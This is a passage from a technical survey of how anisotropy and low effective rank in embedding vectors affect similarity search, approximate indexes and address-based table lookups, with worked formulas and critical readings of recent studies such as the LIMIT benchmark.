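where the *σ*<sub>k</sub> are the singular values of the matrix. This is 1 divided by the strongest direction's share, so it contains no more information than the first-principal-component share does, apart from the lack of centring. They also compute it for each click event separately, on the matrix of vectors that belong to that event. A low value means that one event's fields or tokens have similar vectors. It does not show whether the rows within a single field's table are alike, which was the subject of Guo and colleagues' work. The stable rank of such a matrix can also never exceed the number of fields or tokens.

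On two public advertising datasets, Criteo and Avazu, the rank fell steadily with depth in two older designs. In RankMixer, it rose slightly after each mixing step and fell after each feed-forward step. The final rank was only just above that of the fetched rows on Criteo, and on Avazu the rank fell more than it rose.

Li and colleagues support this with two theorems, which are less informative than their measurements. The first shows that the sum of the original matrix and its rearranged copy has about twice the smaller of their stable ranks, assuming the two matrices are nearly orthogonal and their strongest directions do not reinforce each other. Mixing would then nearly double the rank when the two stable ranks are similar. The observed rises were much smaller, so either the rearranged copies have a much lower rank or the assumptions do not hold well in trained models. The second theorem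 shows that a feed-forward network with random weights tends to lower the rank, but it applies one network to all tokens, whereas RankMixer trains a separate network for each token. Separate networks can send identical tokens to different outputs, which raises the rank.

Their design, RankElastor, changes both steps. It replaces the fixed exchange of segments with a learned matrix that can mix any coordinate of any token with any other, and it adds gates to the feed-forward networks. RankElastor's representations had a much higher effective rank than RankMixer's. Its AUC, the probability that the model scores a random clicked advertisement above a random unclicked one, beat the strongest competitor's by more than 0.001, a worthwhile gain by the standards of this field. We cannot credit the improvement to the higher rank alone, because a fully learned mixing matrix also lets the model represent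 interactions that RankMixer cannot. Because RankElastor acts only after the lookup, a higher rank in its layers does not imply that the stored tables have stopped collapsing.

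## When does anisotropy make similarity search return the wrong rows?

Anisotropy makes similarity search return the wrong rows when rows have different amounts of a shared direction for reasons unrelated to meaning, or when they vary along so few directions that unrelated rows match a query by accident. A direction that all rows share equally does not change which row the search returns. The number of coordinates separately limits the search, even when the rows are perfectly spread.

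### Rows with equal shares of a common direction

Write each row as *x* = *m**c* + *z*. Here *c* is a direction of length 1 that all rows share, *m* is the amount of it in this row, and *z* is the row's own part, at right angles to *c*. Write the query the same way, with own part *z*′. If *m* and the length of *z* are the same for the query and every row, then

$$\cos(q,x)=\frac{m^2+z\cdot z'}{m^2+\lVert z\rVert^2}$$

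Only *z*·*z*′ differs from row to row, so the ranking is the same as it would be without *c*. This holds even if the query's *m* differs from the rows', because changing it affects every row's score in the same way. But *c* shrinks the gaps between scores. With *m* = 3 and ‖*z*‖ = 1, as in table A of the section on measurement, every gap is a tenth of what it would be without *c*, and all cosines lie between 0.8 and 1.

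Small gaps between scores cause problems when a system does more than rank exact scores. For example, a system that returns every row scoring above 0.7 would return this entire table, so a threshold that works for one encoder can be useless for another.

Rounding can also reverse the order of close scores. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues, 2026) shows that the top result is guaranteed to stay on top only if its lead is more than twice the largest rounding error, since rounding may lower the best score and raise the runner-up's. In the paper's experiments, rounding the numbers inside embedding models changed 14–46% of top results, even in models whose classification accuracy held up. A changed result is not always worse, but training does not ensure that the top row leads by much, because it only compares each relevant row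 with a sample of irrelevant ones.

Suppose a system stores unit vectors with 768 coordinates in 4 bits each, using 16 evenly spaced levels that span four standard deviations either side of zero. A formula in *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (2026) gives an error of about 0.008 in each score when both the rows and the query are rounded. A lead of 0.05 is six times the error, but the shared direction would cut it to 0.005, which is smaller than the error. With 8 bits, the error is only 0.0005, so even the smaller lead is usually safe. Across 12 pairs of encoder and document collection, the ratio of lead to error predicted how often the top document survived rounding, with a rank correlation of 0.94 at 4 bits and 0.99 at 3 bits.

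Approximate search, which saves time by skipping most of the table, can have the same problem. One method draws random planes through the origin and records which side of each plane a vector lies on. Vectors on the same side of most planes are probably close in angle. With 64 planes and no shared direction, a row with *z*·*z*′ = 0.6 differs from the query on about 19 planes and an unrelated row on about 32. With *m* = 3, the counts are about 6 and 9, close enough that chance often reverses their order. Methods that use Euclidean distance avoid the problem if the query has the same *m* as the rows, because subtracting one vector from the other cancels the shared part.

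### Rows with unequal shares

If *m* varies between rows, the ranking can change. Suppose a query has *m* = 3 and all own parts have length 1.

| Row | *m* | *z*·*z*′ | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, same share as the query | 3 | 0.6 | 0.960 |
| Relevant, smaller share | 1 | 0.6 | 0.805 |
| Own part identical to the query's | 1 | 1 | 0.894 |
| Irrelevant, same share as the query | 3 | 0 | 0.900 |
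| Irrelevant, very large share | 10 | 0 | 0.944 |

The relevant row with *m* = 1 has a cosine similarity of 3.6/(√10 × √2) = 0.805, while the irrelevant row with *m* = 3 scores 9/10 and so ranks higher. The irrelevant row would also rank above a row with *m* = 1 whose own part matches the query's exactly. Ranking by inner product makes the error worse, with scores of 3.6 and 9.

The relevant row needs an *m* of at least 1.55 to outrank the irrelevant one, so when the gap in meaning is large, the ranking can stay correct even if *m* varies quite a lot. Smaller gaps are easier to reverse. Near *m* = 3, adding 0.1 to an irrelevant row's *m* raises its score as much as adding 0.03 to its *z*·*z*′, which is nearly the typical size of an accidental match in 768 dimensions (0.036).

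The first principal component's share of variance after centring shows whether *m* varies, which the mean cosine does not. If *m* has a standard deviation of 1, for example, half of the variance after centring lies along *c*. A high share is not always a fault, because *m* could carry something a query needs, such as a document's language. But the dominant coordinates that Timkey and van Schijndel found respond to first tokens and full stops, which carry little information about meaning. Across Parupudi's 19 encoders, the largest coordinate's share had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the gain from replacing cosine with another similarity measure.

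### Hubs

The row with *m* = 10 in the table scores about 0.944 with every query whose *m* is 3, and its own part changes that score by at most about 0.03. It outranks any ordinary row whose *z*·*z*′ is below about 0.44. If few rows match each query that well, this row will rank near the top of almost every result list.

In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) counted how often each point in a data set appears among the *k* nearest neighbours of the other points. The average count is always *k*, but the counts become lopsided as the data varies along more directions. A few points, called hubs, appear in a great many lists, while many points appear in none. Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data.

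If the rows are Gaussian in *r* dimensions, the squared distance from a query to a row is ‖*x*‖² + ‖*q*‖² − 2*x*·*q*. Across rows, the first term has variance 2*r* and the last has 4*r*, so a third of the variation depends on the row alone and brings the same rows, those with small norms, closer to every query. In few dimensions, a query usually has some rows very close to it, and these rank above rows near the centre. In many dimensions, nearly all rows are about equally far away, so being near the centre often determines which rows are returned.

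Cosine search ignores length, so it avoids hubs caused by differences in row length. Hubs still form when the common direction's share of each row, *m*, varies, because rows with a large share point close to the axis of the cone. Running a sample of queries and counting how often each row appears in the results can reveal hubs.

### Accidental matches when the rows use few directions

Now suppose there is no common direction and the rows point randomly within *r* dimensions. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, give the exact chance that one such row has a cosine above *t* with the query. It is the fraction of the sphere's surface within that angle of the query:

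$$P(t)=\tfrac12\,I_{1-t^2}\!\left(\tfrac{r-1}{2},\tfrac12\right)$$

where *I* is the regularised incomplete beta function. This is roughly (1 − *t*²)<sup>r/2</sup>, times factors that vary slowly. Among *N* rows, the best accidental match should be near the cosine at which *N* × *P*(*t*) = 1, so

$$t\approx\sqrt{1-N^{-2/r}}$$

The closest pair in the whole table is even closer, because there are about *N*²/2 pairs. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) proves a result for this case with 4 in place of the 2. The table below gives the best match for a single query among a million rows. The last column is the expected number of irrelevant rows that outrank a relevant row whose cosine with the query is 0.6.

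| Directions used, *r* | Approximate formula | Exact formula | Irrelevant rows above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 180 |

The number of directions matters much more than the number of rows. At *r* = 768, going from a million rows to a billion raises the approximate figure only from 0.19 to 0.23.

For a real table, the participation ratio is a reasonable first guess at *r* if the variance is spread fairly evenly over the directions in use, but a bad one if a single direction dominates. Table B has a participation ratio of 1.2, and using that as *r* would imply accidental cosines of nearly 1. But among rows on the same side of its shared line, the own parts still spread over almost 1,000 directions. It is better to treat such a table as one where *m* varies and to count *r* over the own parts.

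*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure, *G*, that covers both faults. *G* is the mean score of relevant documents minus the mean score of irrelevant ones, divided by the standard deviation of the irrelevant scores. The chance that an irrelevant document outranks a relevant one falls roughly exponentially with *G*². If all rows have an equal share of a common direction, the gap between the means and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so *G* doesn't change. Unequal shares increase the standard deviation. With random rows in *r* dimensions and a relevant cosine of 0.6, *G* is 0.6√*r*, so it falls as the rank falls.

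Reimers and Gurevych tested trained encoders by searching an index of relevant passages and random strings of letters. With 100 million strings, a 768-coordinate encoder ranked a random string above the relevant passage for 7.0% of queries, and a 128-coordinate encoder did so for 8.1%. Keyword search never made this mistake. If the vectors spread evenly over 768 directions, the highest accidental cosine would be only about 0.2 and hardly any query should fail. Reimers and Gurevych conclude that the encoders use a small part of the space, but the vectors of random strings cluster together, so 100 million of them are far from 100 million independent draws. The 768-coordinate encoder's failure rate rose only from 2.1% to 7.0% as the number of strings grew a thousandfold, so the test is better evidence about strange inputs than about the rank of ordinary documents.

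### Sets of rows that no query can return

Some searches must return several rows, and too few dimensions can rule out certain combinations however well the rows are spread. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (Balne, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) assigns each row the region of query directions in which it scores highest. Each possible set of top results also has a region, and if that region is empty, no query returns the set. For example, with four rows on a circle at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, a query can return any two neighbours as its top two, but never two opposite rows. In three dimensions, four rows at the corners of a regular tetrahedron allow all six pairs.

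Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general bound. Suppose that for every set of *k* rows out of *n*, some query scores all *k* at least 2*γ* above every other row, with all vectors of length 1. Then the number of dimensions *d* satisfies

$$d\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

If row *i* is only in the first of two sets and row *j* is only in the second, the first set's query must score *i* at least 2*γ* above *j*, and the second set's query must score *j* at least 2*γ* above *i*. The difference between the queries therefore has an inner product of at least 4*γ* with the difference between the rows. The rows are unit vectors, so they are at most 2 apart, which means the queries must be at least 2*γ* apart. Only a limited number of unit vectors in *d* dimensions can all be that far from each other,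 and each set needs its own query, so the number of sets is limited too.

With a gap of 0.2, a million rows need at least 12 dimensions for all pairs, 52 for all sets of ten, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Many encoders produce about 1,000 coordinates. However, a gap of 0.2 is impossible for sets of 100 or 1,000, whatever the dimension. The conference version of *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the largest possible gap is about 1/√*k* when *n* is much larger than *k*, which is 0.1 for sets of 100. At this gap, the bound of Weller and colleagues falls from 425 to 335.

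Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*) is necessary and sufficient for a gap of that order. The required number of dimensions therefore grows only logarithmically with the table's size, *n*, but almost in proportion to *k*, the number of results that must appear together.

### The LIMIT test

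Weller and colleagues also built a data set called LIMIT to show the problem in ordinary language. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?". Each query has exactly two relevant documents, drawn from a pool of 46, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs.

The task is easy for a person, but the best single-vector models found at most about 20% of the relevant documents in their top 100 results (recall@100). On a version with only the 46 relevant documents, no embedding model reached 60% recall in its top two results. A keyword search scored nearly perfectly on the full set, but its score dropped by almost 90% when the documents used synonyms.

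A shortage of dimensions is unlikely to explain these failures. When Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, without any language model, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents. The models they tested had at least 1,024.

S and colleagues point out that five dimensions are enough in principle for pairs, since 2*k* + 1 dimensions suffice when each query has *k* relevant documents. To see this, we can number the rows and store row *j* as (1, *j*, *j*², *j*³, *j*⁴). Its inner product with a query is then a polynomial in *j*, with the query's coordinates as the coefficients. To return rows *a* and *b*, we choose the query whose polynomial is ½ − (*j* − *a*)²(*j* − *b*)², which equals ½ at *a* and *b* and is at most −½ at every other whole number. Scaling the rows to length 1 doesn't change these signs, but it makes the margins tiny. For 46 rows, Bangachev and colleagues can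 guarantee a margin of only about 10<sup>−8</sup> for a five-dimensional construction of this kind, which is too small to rely on in 32-bit arithmetic.

This reply addresses the first version of Weller and colleagues' theorem, which required only that relevant documents score higher by any amount. The current version requires a minimum gap, but it doesn't explain the results on LIMIT either. Suppose each attribute had a random direction in 1,024 dimensions and each document were the sum of its 48 attributes. A query's cosine with a relevant document would be about 0.14, compared with chance cosines of about 0.03, and relevant documents would be in the top 100 roughly 95% of the time. For the 1,024-coordinate Qwen3 model that S and colleagues tested, the figure was 2.7%.

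They attribute much of the failure to unfamiliar data, because training the model on part of LIMIT raised recall@10 on the rest from about 1% to 40%. But much of that gain may come from learning which documents to rank first, since the same 46 documents are the relevant ones in both parts. A model that ranked those 46 first, in random order, would have a recall@10 of 22% and a recall@50 of 100%, and the trained model's recall@50 was also 100%. When the training queries instead named two attributes each, recall@2 reached 28%, compared with 4% for randomly ordering the 46, so the model did learn more than which documents to rank first. Weller and colleagues trained on attributes that do not appear in the test and reached a recall@10 of only 2.8%.

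### A good query may exist that the encoder never produces

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested how well search could work over a fixed table of document vectors. For each query, they used the known answers to find the vector that best separates the relevant documents from the rest. Searching with these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents on nearly all of 20 data sets, even with a small encoder of 768 coordinates. The exception was a collection with a median of 529 relevant documents per query. Trained query encoders rarely retrieved more than 50%.

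The encoders had mostly memorised their training queries. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, fine-tuned models found 96–98% of the relevant documents for training queries but only 15–25% for new ones. On LIMIT, a larger Qwen3 model learned the training queries perfectly but scored 6.8% on the rest. This is some evidence that embedding dimension is not the main barrier in current benchmarks, though Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends partly on how they trained the encoders.

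In the common-direction model, a table can pass their test and still fail in use. In the example above, a query with the same own part but *m* = 0 would score 0.42 with the relevant row and 0 with the irrelevant one. Directly optimised vectors can leave out the shared direction in this way, but a trained encoder that gives its queries a large share of it will still return the wrong row.

Wikum and colleagues also prove that finding the right encoder can be hard. In their artificial task, each query is a list of keywords, and the correct documents depend on whether certain hidden groups of keywords occur an odd or even number of times. A small neural network can represent a perfect encoder. But any learner that uses only averages over the training data, as common training methods approximately do, needs exponentially many averages to beat random guessing. A method that uses individual examples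 can solve the task quickly, so the proof doesn't show that real retrieval tasks are this hard.

Dimension becomes a barrier when relevance follows more complex rules. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs tasks where a single vector per document needs exponentially many dimensions to rank every relevant document above the rest, while a modest set of vectors per document is enough. On its benchmark, ANDOR, fine-tuning barely improved single-vector models but substantially improved multi-vector models.

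## How much does anisotropy hurt similarity search in practice?

Anisotropy does the most damage when a language model's raw hidden states are compared by cosine similarity. In the largest comparison so far, removing a few dominant directions closed about a third of the gap between these models and encoders with well-spread vectors. Many encoders trained for search also produce vectors that lie in a narrow cone, but they usually rank documents well anyway. With some types of index, however, a narrow cone can make approximate search miss most of the correct results.

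### Nineteen encoders and nineteen similarity measures

Parupudi compared 19 ways of scoring a pair of vectors on each of 19 encoders with 22 million to seven billion parameters. The measures included cosine, inner product, Euclidean distance and L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. Another replaced each coordinate with its rank within the vector and correlated the two lists of ranks.

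Parupudi tested on sentence pairs from seven datasets. Three have human similarity ratings, two label pairs as paraphrases or not, and two label whether one sentence follows from the other. For each encoder, measure and dataset, Parupudi calculated the Spearman correlation between scores and labels, which is 1 when the two orderings agree perfectly.

In ten of the encoders, no coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. Cosine averaged 0.602 on these, and the best alternative for each dataset added only 0.001. On the other nine, cosine averaged 0.324 and the best alternative added 0.055. Picking the best alternative for each dataset slightly overstates the gain, but the rank-based measure alone added 0.053 and L1 distance alone added 0.028. Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine on these nine, and the raw inner product did much worse.

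The best-performing measures limit how much one coordinate can contribute. Suppose two vectors with 768 coordinates differ by 30 in one coordinate and by 1 in each of the others. That one coordinate accounts for 54% of the squared Euclidean distance but only 4% of the L1 distance. In the rank-based measure, the largest coordinate gets the highest rank, however large its value is.

| Encoder | Mean cosine | Largest-coordinate share | Gain of the best alternative over cosine |
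|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41% | 0.148 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.57 | 15% | 0.067 |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.91 | 10% | 0.060 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.95 | 8% | 0.057 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.42 | 0.5% | 0.004 |
| BGE-base | 0.32 | 0.3% | about 0 |

The gain from replacing cosine with another measure follows the largest-coordinate share much more closely than the mean cosine. RoBERTa has a far higher mean cosine than Qwen2.5-7B, yet it gains slightly less. E5-large also has a higher mean cosine than Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.70, but its largest coordinate holds only 0.2% of the variance, and cosine works as well for it as any other measure. The algebra in the previous section predicts this, since a direction that all rows share equally doesn't change the ranking.

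Across all 19 encoders, the gain had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the largest-coordinate share, 0.94 with the first-principal-component share and 0.69 with the mean cosine. GPT-2 is an extreme point, and leaving it out lowers the first correlation to 0.91. Vector length does not explain the gains, which were practically the same after Parupudi scaled every vector to length 1.

### Removing the dominant directions

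To test whether the dominant directions cause the problem, Parupudi deleted the strongest principal components from each encoder's vectors and scored the pairs again. On the nine encoders with a dominant coordinate, deleting one component raised cosine's score from 0.324 to 0.364, and deleting ten raised it to 0.417. The best alternative's advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. On the ten well-spread encoders, deleting ten components lowered cosine's score by 0.014, so their strongest directions carry useful information.

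As a control, Parupudi deleted ten random directions instead, and the alternatives kept 90% of their advantage on the nine encoders. This control is weaker than it looks, because ten random directions out of 768 hold only about 1.3% of the variance on average, so deleting them could hardly have changed anything. It rules out that losing any ten dimensions helps, but it doesn't separate the dominant directions' effect on cosine from the effect of whatever else they encode. Parupudi also doesn't claim that the experiment is a clean causal proof.

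GPT-2 is the most extreme case. One coordinate holds 41% of its variance, its participation ratio is about 2 out of 768, and random pairs of sentences have an average cosine of 0.996. The best alternative to cosine scores 0.148 higher, a relative improvement of 59%. Deleting the top ten components cuts that lead to 0.016, while deleting ten random directions raises it to 0.21. The random directions hold so little variance that deleting them should not have such an effect, so the GPT-2 figures may be sensitive to processing details.

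After the repair, the nine encoders are still far behind the other ten. Deleting ten components closes about a third of the gap between 0.324 and 0.602, and switching to the best alternative closes about a fifth. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from training, since nearly all the well-spread encoders were trained on sentence similarity.

The datasets contain short, mostly English texts, and Parupudi lists long documents as untested. The task could also exaggerate the harm to document search, because each dataset's correlation ranks all the sentence pairs together, whereas a search only ranks documents against the same query. Suppose that every document has an amount *m* = 3 of a common direction and an own part of length 1, as in the previous section. One query also has *m* = 3, and another has *m* = 1. An irrelevant document scores 0.900 with the first query, and a relevant one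 scores only 0.805 with the second. Both searches rank their documents correctly, but the irrelevant pair's higher score lowers a correlation over all the pairs.

Pairwise tests can also understate the harm because they have no large table in which a hub or an accidental match could outrank the right answer. The 0.055 gain is therefore good evidence about scoring sentence pairs with raw hidden states, but only a rough guide to how much anisotropy would hurt a search system.

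### Repeated texts and blended texts

Encoders can perform similarly even when their embeddings occupy cones of very different widths. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the average cosine similarity between sentences from five text collections and found 0.16 for all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.77 for gte-large. They nevertheless describe the models they compared as broadly similar in practical use. They argue that a narrow cone does little harm in itself, and that problems start when an encoder has to blend unrelated content into one vector.

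Most encoders compute a text's vector by pooling, which means taking an average, often weighted, of the vectors of its tokens. Gao and colleagues treat the result as an average of sentence vectors. If a text has *k* sentences whose vectors have length 1, and *D* is the average of 1 minus the cosine over pairs of sentences, then the average cosine between the pooled vector and its own sentences is

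$$\sqrt{1-\frac{k-1}{k}\,D}$$

For one sentence repeated ten times, *D* is 0 and the cosine between the pooled vector and the sentence is 1. For ten random sentences from scientific abstracts, encoded by the model bge-large, *D* is about 0.505 and the cosine is 0.74.

In the same averaging model, a query identical to a stored sentence has a cosine of 1 with that sentence and about 0.50 with an average other sentence before blending. After blending, its cosine is 0.74 with a row that contains the sentence and 0.67 with a row that doesn't, so the gap shrinks from 0.50 to 0.07. The average cosine between two blended rows also rises from 0.50 to 0.91, because averaging partly cancels what is distinct to each sentence but keeps what they share. Averaging unrelated content causes both the narrower cone and the weaker match, so the cone need not be the cause of the errors.

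Real encoders read a text as a whole instead of averaging the vectors of its sentences. But in all 25 combinations of model and collection that Gao and colleagues tested, texts with more varied sentences tended to have vectors further from their sentences' vectors, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.99.

They then tested search directly. From each sentence, they made rows two, five or ten sentences long by repeating it, joining it to the sentences that follow it, or joining it to random sentences from the collection. Using 1,000 sentences as queries, they compared the results from each new table with those from the original table of single sentences.

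Repetition narrowed the cone slightly, and the top result stayed the same for 98–100% of queries. On the scientific abstracts, random blending into ten-sentence rows reduced the average distance between rows about three times as much as repetition did. With bge-large, the top result stayed the same for about 57% of queries after random blending and for about 42% when the rows were ten consecutive sentences.

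The experiment makes repetition look safer than it is and blending look worse. The top result in the original table is the query sentence itself, which is the easiest match to preserve. Among the top three or five results, roughly 20–30% changed even with repetition. In the blended tables, each sentence appears in about ten different rows, but only one counts as correct. Consecutive rows also share nine of their ten sentences, so they are hard to tell apart. This overlap may explain why joining neighbouring sentences lowered the top-result figure more than random blending did, although random blends are more varied.

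A comparison across encoders supports the main claim better. E5-large has an average cosine similarity of 0.77 between sentences from the scientific abstracts, but repeating text hardly ever changed its top result. Joining ten consecutive sentences left only about 21% of its top five results unchanged. The embeddings lay in a narrow cone in both cases, but the large loss came with joining different sentences.

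### Narrow cones in trained retrievers

A cone could also make a retriever fragile when users phrase their queries badly. Li and colleagues measured mean cosine and IsoScore separately for dense retrievers, altered queries in several ways, and recorded how much result quality dropped. Across seven retrievers, a higher mean cosine between document vectors went with a larger drop. For misspelled queries, the correlation was 0.92 on Natural Questions, 0.91 on MS MARCO (web search queries), and 0.75 on HotpotQA (questions that require combining several documents). For queries with words replaced by synonyms, it was 0.85, 0.97 and 0.71. IsoScore had no consistent relationship with fragility.

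Seven retrievers are few, and they differ in size, architecture and training data as well as geometry. Li and colleagues therefore tried to change only the cone, by fine-tuning a small Qwen3 retriever with an added penalty on the cosine between documents. On a collection of financial questions, the mean cosine fell from 0.801 to 0.139, but the quality score for the top ten results stayed at 35.5. The retriever did not become consistently more robust to altered queries either. A penalty like this can lower the mean cosine by removing a component that all documents share, which would leave the ranking unchanged. Li and colleagues recommend using mean cosine as a warning sign to investigate, not as something to optimise.

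A narrow cone can cause more trouble when a model produces the query vector without writing a query. In *LatentRAG*, Zheng and Worring (2026) worked with search agents, which are language models that answer a question by running several searches in a row. For each search, their agent passes its hidden states, rather than a written query, through a small adapter to the retriever, which turns them into a query vector. Training pushes this vector to score documents much as the written query would have.

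The study tested five retrievers on seven question-answering benchmarks. One of them, e5-base-v2, has a severe cone, with almost all of its vectors for 21 million Wikipedia passages pointing in nearly the same direction. With text queries, it had the highest average accuracy of the five, 44.1% with one agent (Search-R1) and 45.4% with another (AutoRefine). When the agents' hidden states replaced the text, its accuracy fell by 4.0% and 3.6% in relative terms, and it dropped to fourth and third place, respectively. Changes for the other four retrievers ranged from a 2.7% fall to a 2.5% gain.

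Zheng and Worring suggest that small errors in the query vector lead to very different results when all the documents lie close together. This fits the shrinking gaps described in the previous section. However, the evidence is thin, because it is a loss of less than two percentage points in a single encoder, and the five retrievers also differ in other ways. The case does show that exact search can be excellent even when the vectors lie in a narrow cone, and that the cone may matter more once something adds error to the vectors.

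### Approximate search

An approximate index adds errors of its own because it skips most of the table or compresses the vectors. In *Closed Forms and Synthetic Twins*, Herman (2026) measured the recall of four types of index, meaning the share of an encoder's own nearest neighbours that the index returns, whether or not those neighbours are relevant. The tests used 17 encoders that store one vector per document and four that store one vector per token. Recall depended on a different property of the vectors for each type of index.

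| Index | How it saves work | What its recall mainly depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length encoding | Combines a document's token vectors into one long vector | Mean cosine between tokens |
| Product quantization | Cuts each vector into segments and stores a short code for each | Correlation between segments |
| Cluster index | Searches only the clusters nearest to the query | How much closer a vector is to its own cluster's centre than to the next one |
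| Graph index | Follows links from one stored vector to its neighbours | Gaps between the best scores and the rest, and cluster structure |

The fixed-length encoding is the only one of the four for which the cone was the main problem. It is designed for ColBERT-style encoders, which keep a vector for every token. They score a document by finding the best-matching document token for each query token and adding up the cosines. The encoding uses random planes to sort the token vectors into buckets, combines the vectors in each bucket, and joins the results into a single vector that an ordinary index can search.

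GTE-ModernColBERT's token vectors have a mean cosine similarity of 0.91, so two typical tokens are only about 24° apart. A random plane separates them 14% of the time, compared with 50% for vectors at right angles. With five random planes, two such tokens land in the same bucket about 48% of the time, compared with 3% for vectors at right angles. Most of a document's tokens therefore end up in a few buckets, where they become hard to tell apart.

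On 25,000 passages, the index's 100 candidates per query contained only 13.6% of the encoder's exact top ten. Subtracting the mean token vector first raised this to 46.8%. In an artificial collection where Herman could strengthen the vectors' shared direction without changing the exact ranking, recall fell from 0.897 to 0.763, so a shared direction alone can cause a loss of this kind. The much larger loss in the real encoder probably has other causes as well, since more than half of the top ten was still missing after centring.

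Seemingly the same encoder works well with a cluster index. In *A Replicability Study of XTR*, Jha, Kriz and Van Durme (2026) studied search engines that group token vectors into clusters and collect every document with a token in the clusters nearest to a query token. They trained two encoders on the same data: a standard ColBERT, with a mean cosine of 0.73 between tokens, and one trained with a method called XTR, with a mean cosine of 0.52. On the collection of financial questions, the search engine considered 26% of the documents per query with the ColBERT encoder. With the XTR encoder, it considered 18% and processed more than twice as many queries per second.

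With an engine that rescores its candidates using the stored token vectors, the narrower cone slowed search but didn't reduce quality. Both encoders, ColBERT and XTR, averaged 48.6 on nine standard search benchmarks. With a faster engine that estimates missing token scores, ColBERT scored 40.2 and XTR 48.2. We can't attribute that difference to the cone, because XTR's training prepares an encoder for this kind of estimate.

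ModernColBERT was the most anisotropic encoder in the study by Jha and colleagues, with an effective dimensionality of 1.2, against 1.8 for their ColBERT and 3.7 for XTR. Yet search with it ran at 31.7 queries per second, close to XTR's 36.7 and well above the 13 to 15 of their ColBERT. They attribute this to its scores, which still fall into two groups that the engine can separate. A cluster index needs relevant clusters to stand out from irrelevant ones, which can happen even when the embeddings all point in similar directions.

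The accuracy of product quantization depends on the axes used to represent the vectors. Herman cut BGE-large's vectors into 16 segments of 64 coordinates and replaced each segment with the nearest of 256 stored patterns, which reduced each vector to 16 bytes. The 100 candidates from this index contained 57.5% of the exact top ten. After a rotation that Herman fitted to the vectors, this rose to 81.7%, although the mean cosine and effective rank did not change. Before the rotation, the segments were correlated, and because the index codes each segment separately, it stored some of the same information several times. BGE-large's variance was evenly balanced between segments, so checking the variances alone would not have revealed the problem.

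To test cluster and graph indexes, Herman built a synthetic table with the same mean and covariance as BGE-large's vectors for 50,000 web passages, so its centred effective rank and first-principal-component share matched the real table's, apart from sampling error. But graph search had a recall of 0.47 on the synthetic table and 0.73 on the real one, and the cluster index had 0.31 on the synthetic table and 0.69 on the real one.

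When Herman also copied the real table's clusters into the synthetic one, recall rose to 0.82 and 0.77, slightly above the real table's values. So two tables with the same effective rank can differ greatly in how easy they are to search. In a separate test, Herman strengthened the shared direction, which lowered graph search recall by at most 0.02 to 0.04, a loss that a longer search could recover. Hubs did not consistently predict graph recall either.

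Herman also used the clustered synthetic tables to predict recall for 17 encoders on about 25,000 documents, without building an index on the real vectors. The average error was 0.039 for graph search and 0.034 for the cluster index. With a million documents, the cluster-index error was only 0.027 when Herman used real queries, but the graph-search error grew to between 0.12 and 0.20. Real tables of that size seem to have fine local structure that helps graph search and that the synthetic tables lack. Extrapolating from smaller synthetic tables and correcting the result with one measured encoder reduced the graph-search error to about 0.03.

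## What can go wrong when rows are fetched by address?

An address lookup never compares vectors, so how a table's vectors are distributed cannot make it return the wrong row. Problems like hubs and accidental matches therefore cannot occur.

Collisions can give a phrase the wrong row, but they depend on the hash function and the table size, not on the vectors. Indexes built to avoid collisions also need a safeguard against wrong rows. The one Lin used for frequent phrases returns a row number for any phrase, even one it doesn't cover, so the system also stores a short fingerprint of each covered phrase and checks lookups against it. With a 16-bit fingerprint, for example, about one uncovered phrase in 65,000 would pass the check and receive another phrase's row.

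### Nearly parallel rows are still different inputs

*Memory Grafting* (Cheng et al.) describes a table of nearly collinear rows as less discriminative. That would be true for a cosine search, but not necessarily for an address lookup, which passes the row to a learned matrix that can scale some directions much more than others.

In table A from the section on measurement, any two rows have a cosine of 0.90 because each is a shared vector of length 3 plus its own vector of length 1. A matrix that removes the shared direction, one of 1,000, and multiplies everything else by √10 returns vectors about as long as the originals and nearly at right angles to one another. This shows that such a projection exists, but not that training will find it.

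Rows that are exactly collinear are harder to separate. The rows (11, 0) and (9, 0) from the first section differ only along the direction they share, so a matrix that cancels that direction would erase both. Multiplying them by any other matrix leaves them in the ratio 11 to 9. Subtracting (10, 0) first would turn them into (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but Engram's formulas for the key and the value contain no such constant.

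If a table's rows span exactly ten directions, its values can move the hidden state along at most ten directions, whatever matrix is applied to them. Later layers can still respond to how far the hidden state moves along each one, but the table has fewer ways to affect the model.

Training can also change the rows of a trained table. A grafted table is frozen, so only the projections and the gate can adapt. The problems below should therefore be greatest for grafted tables.

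### Weak directions take longer to learn

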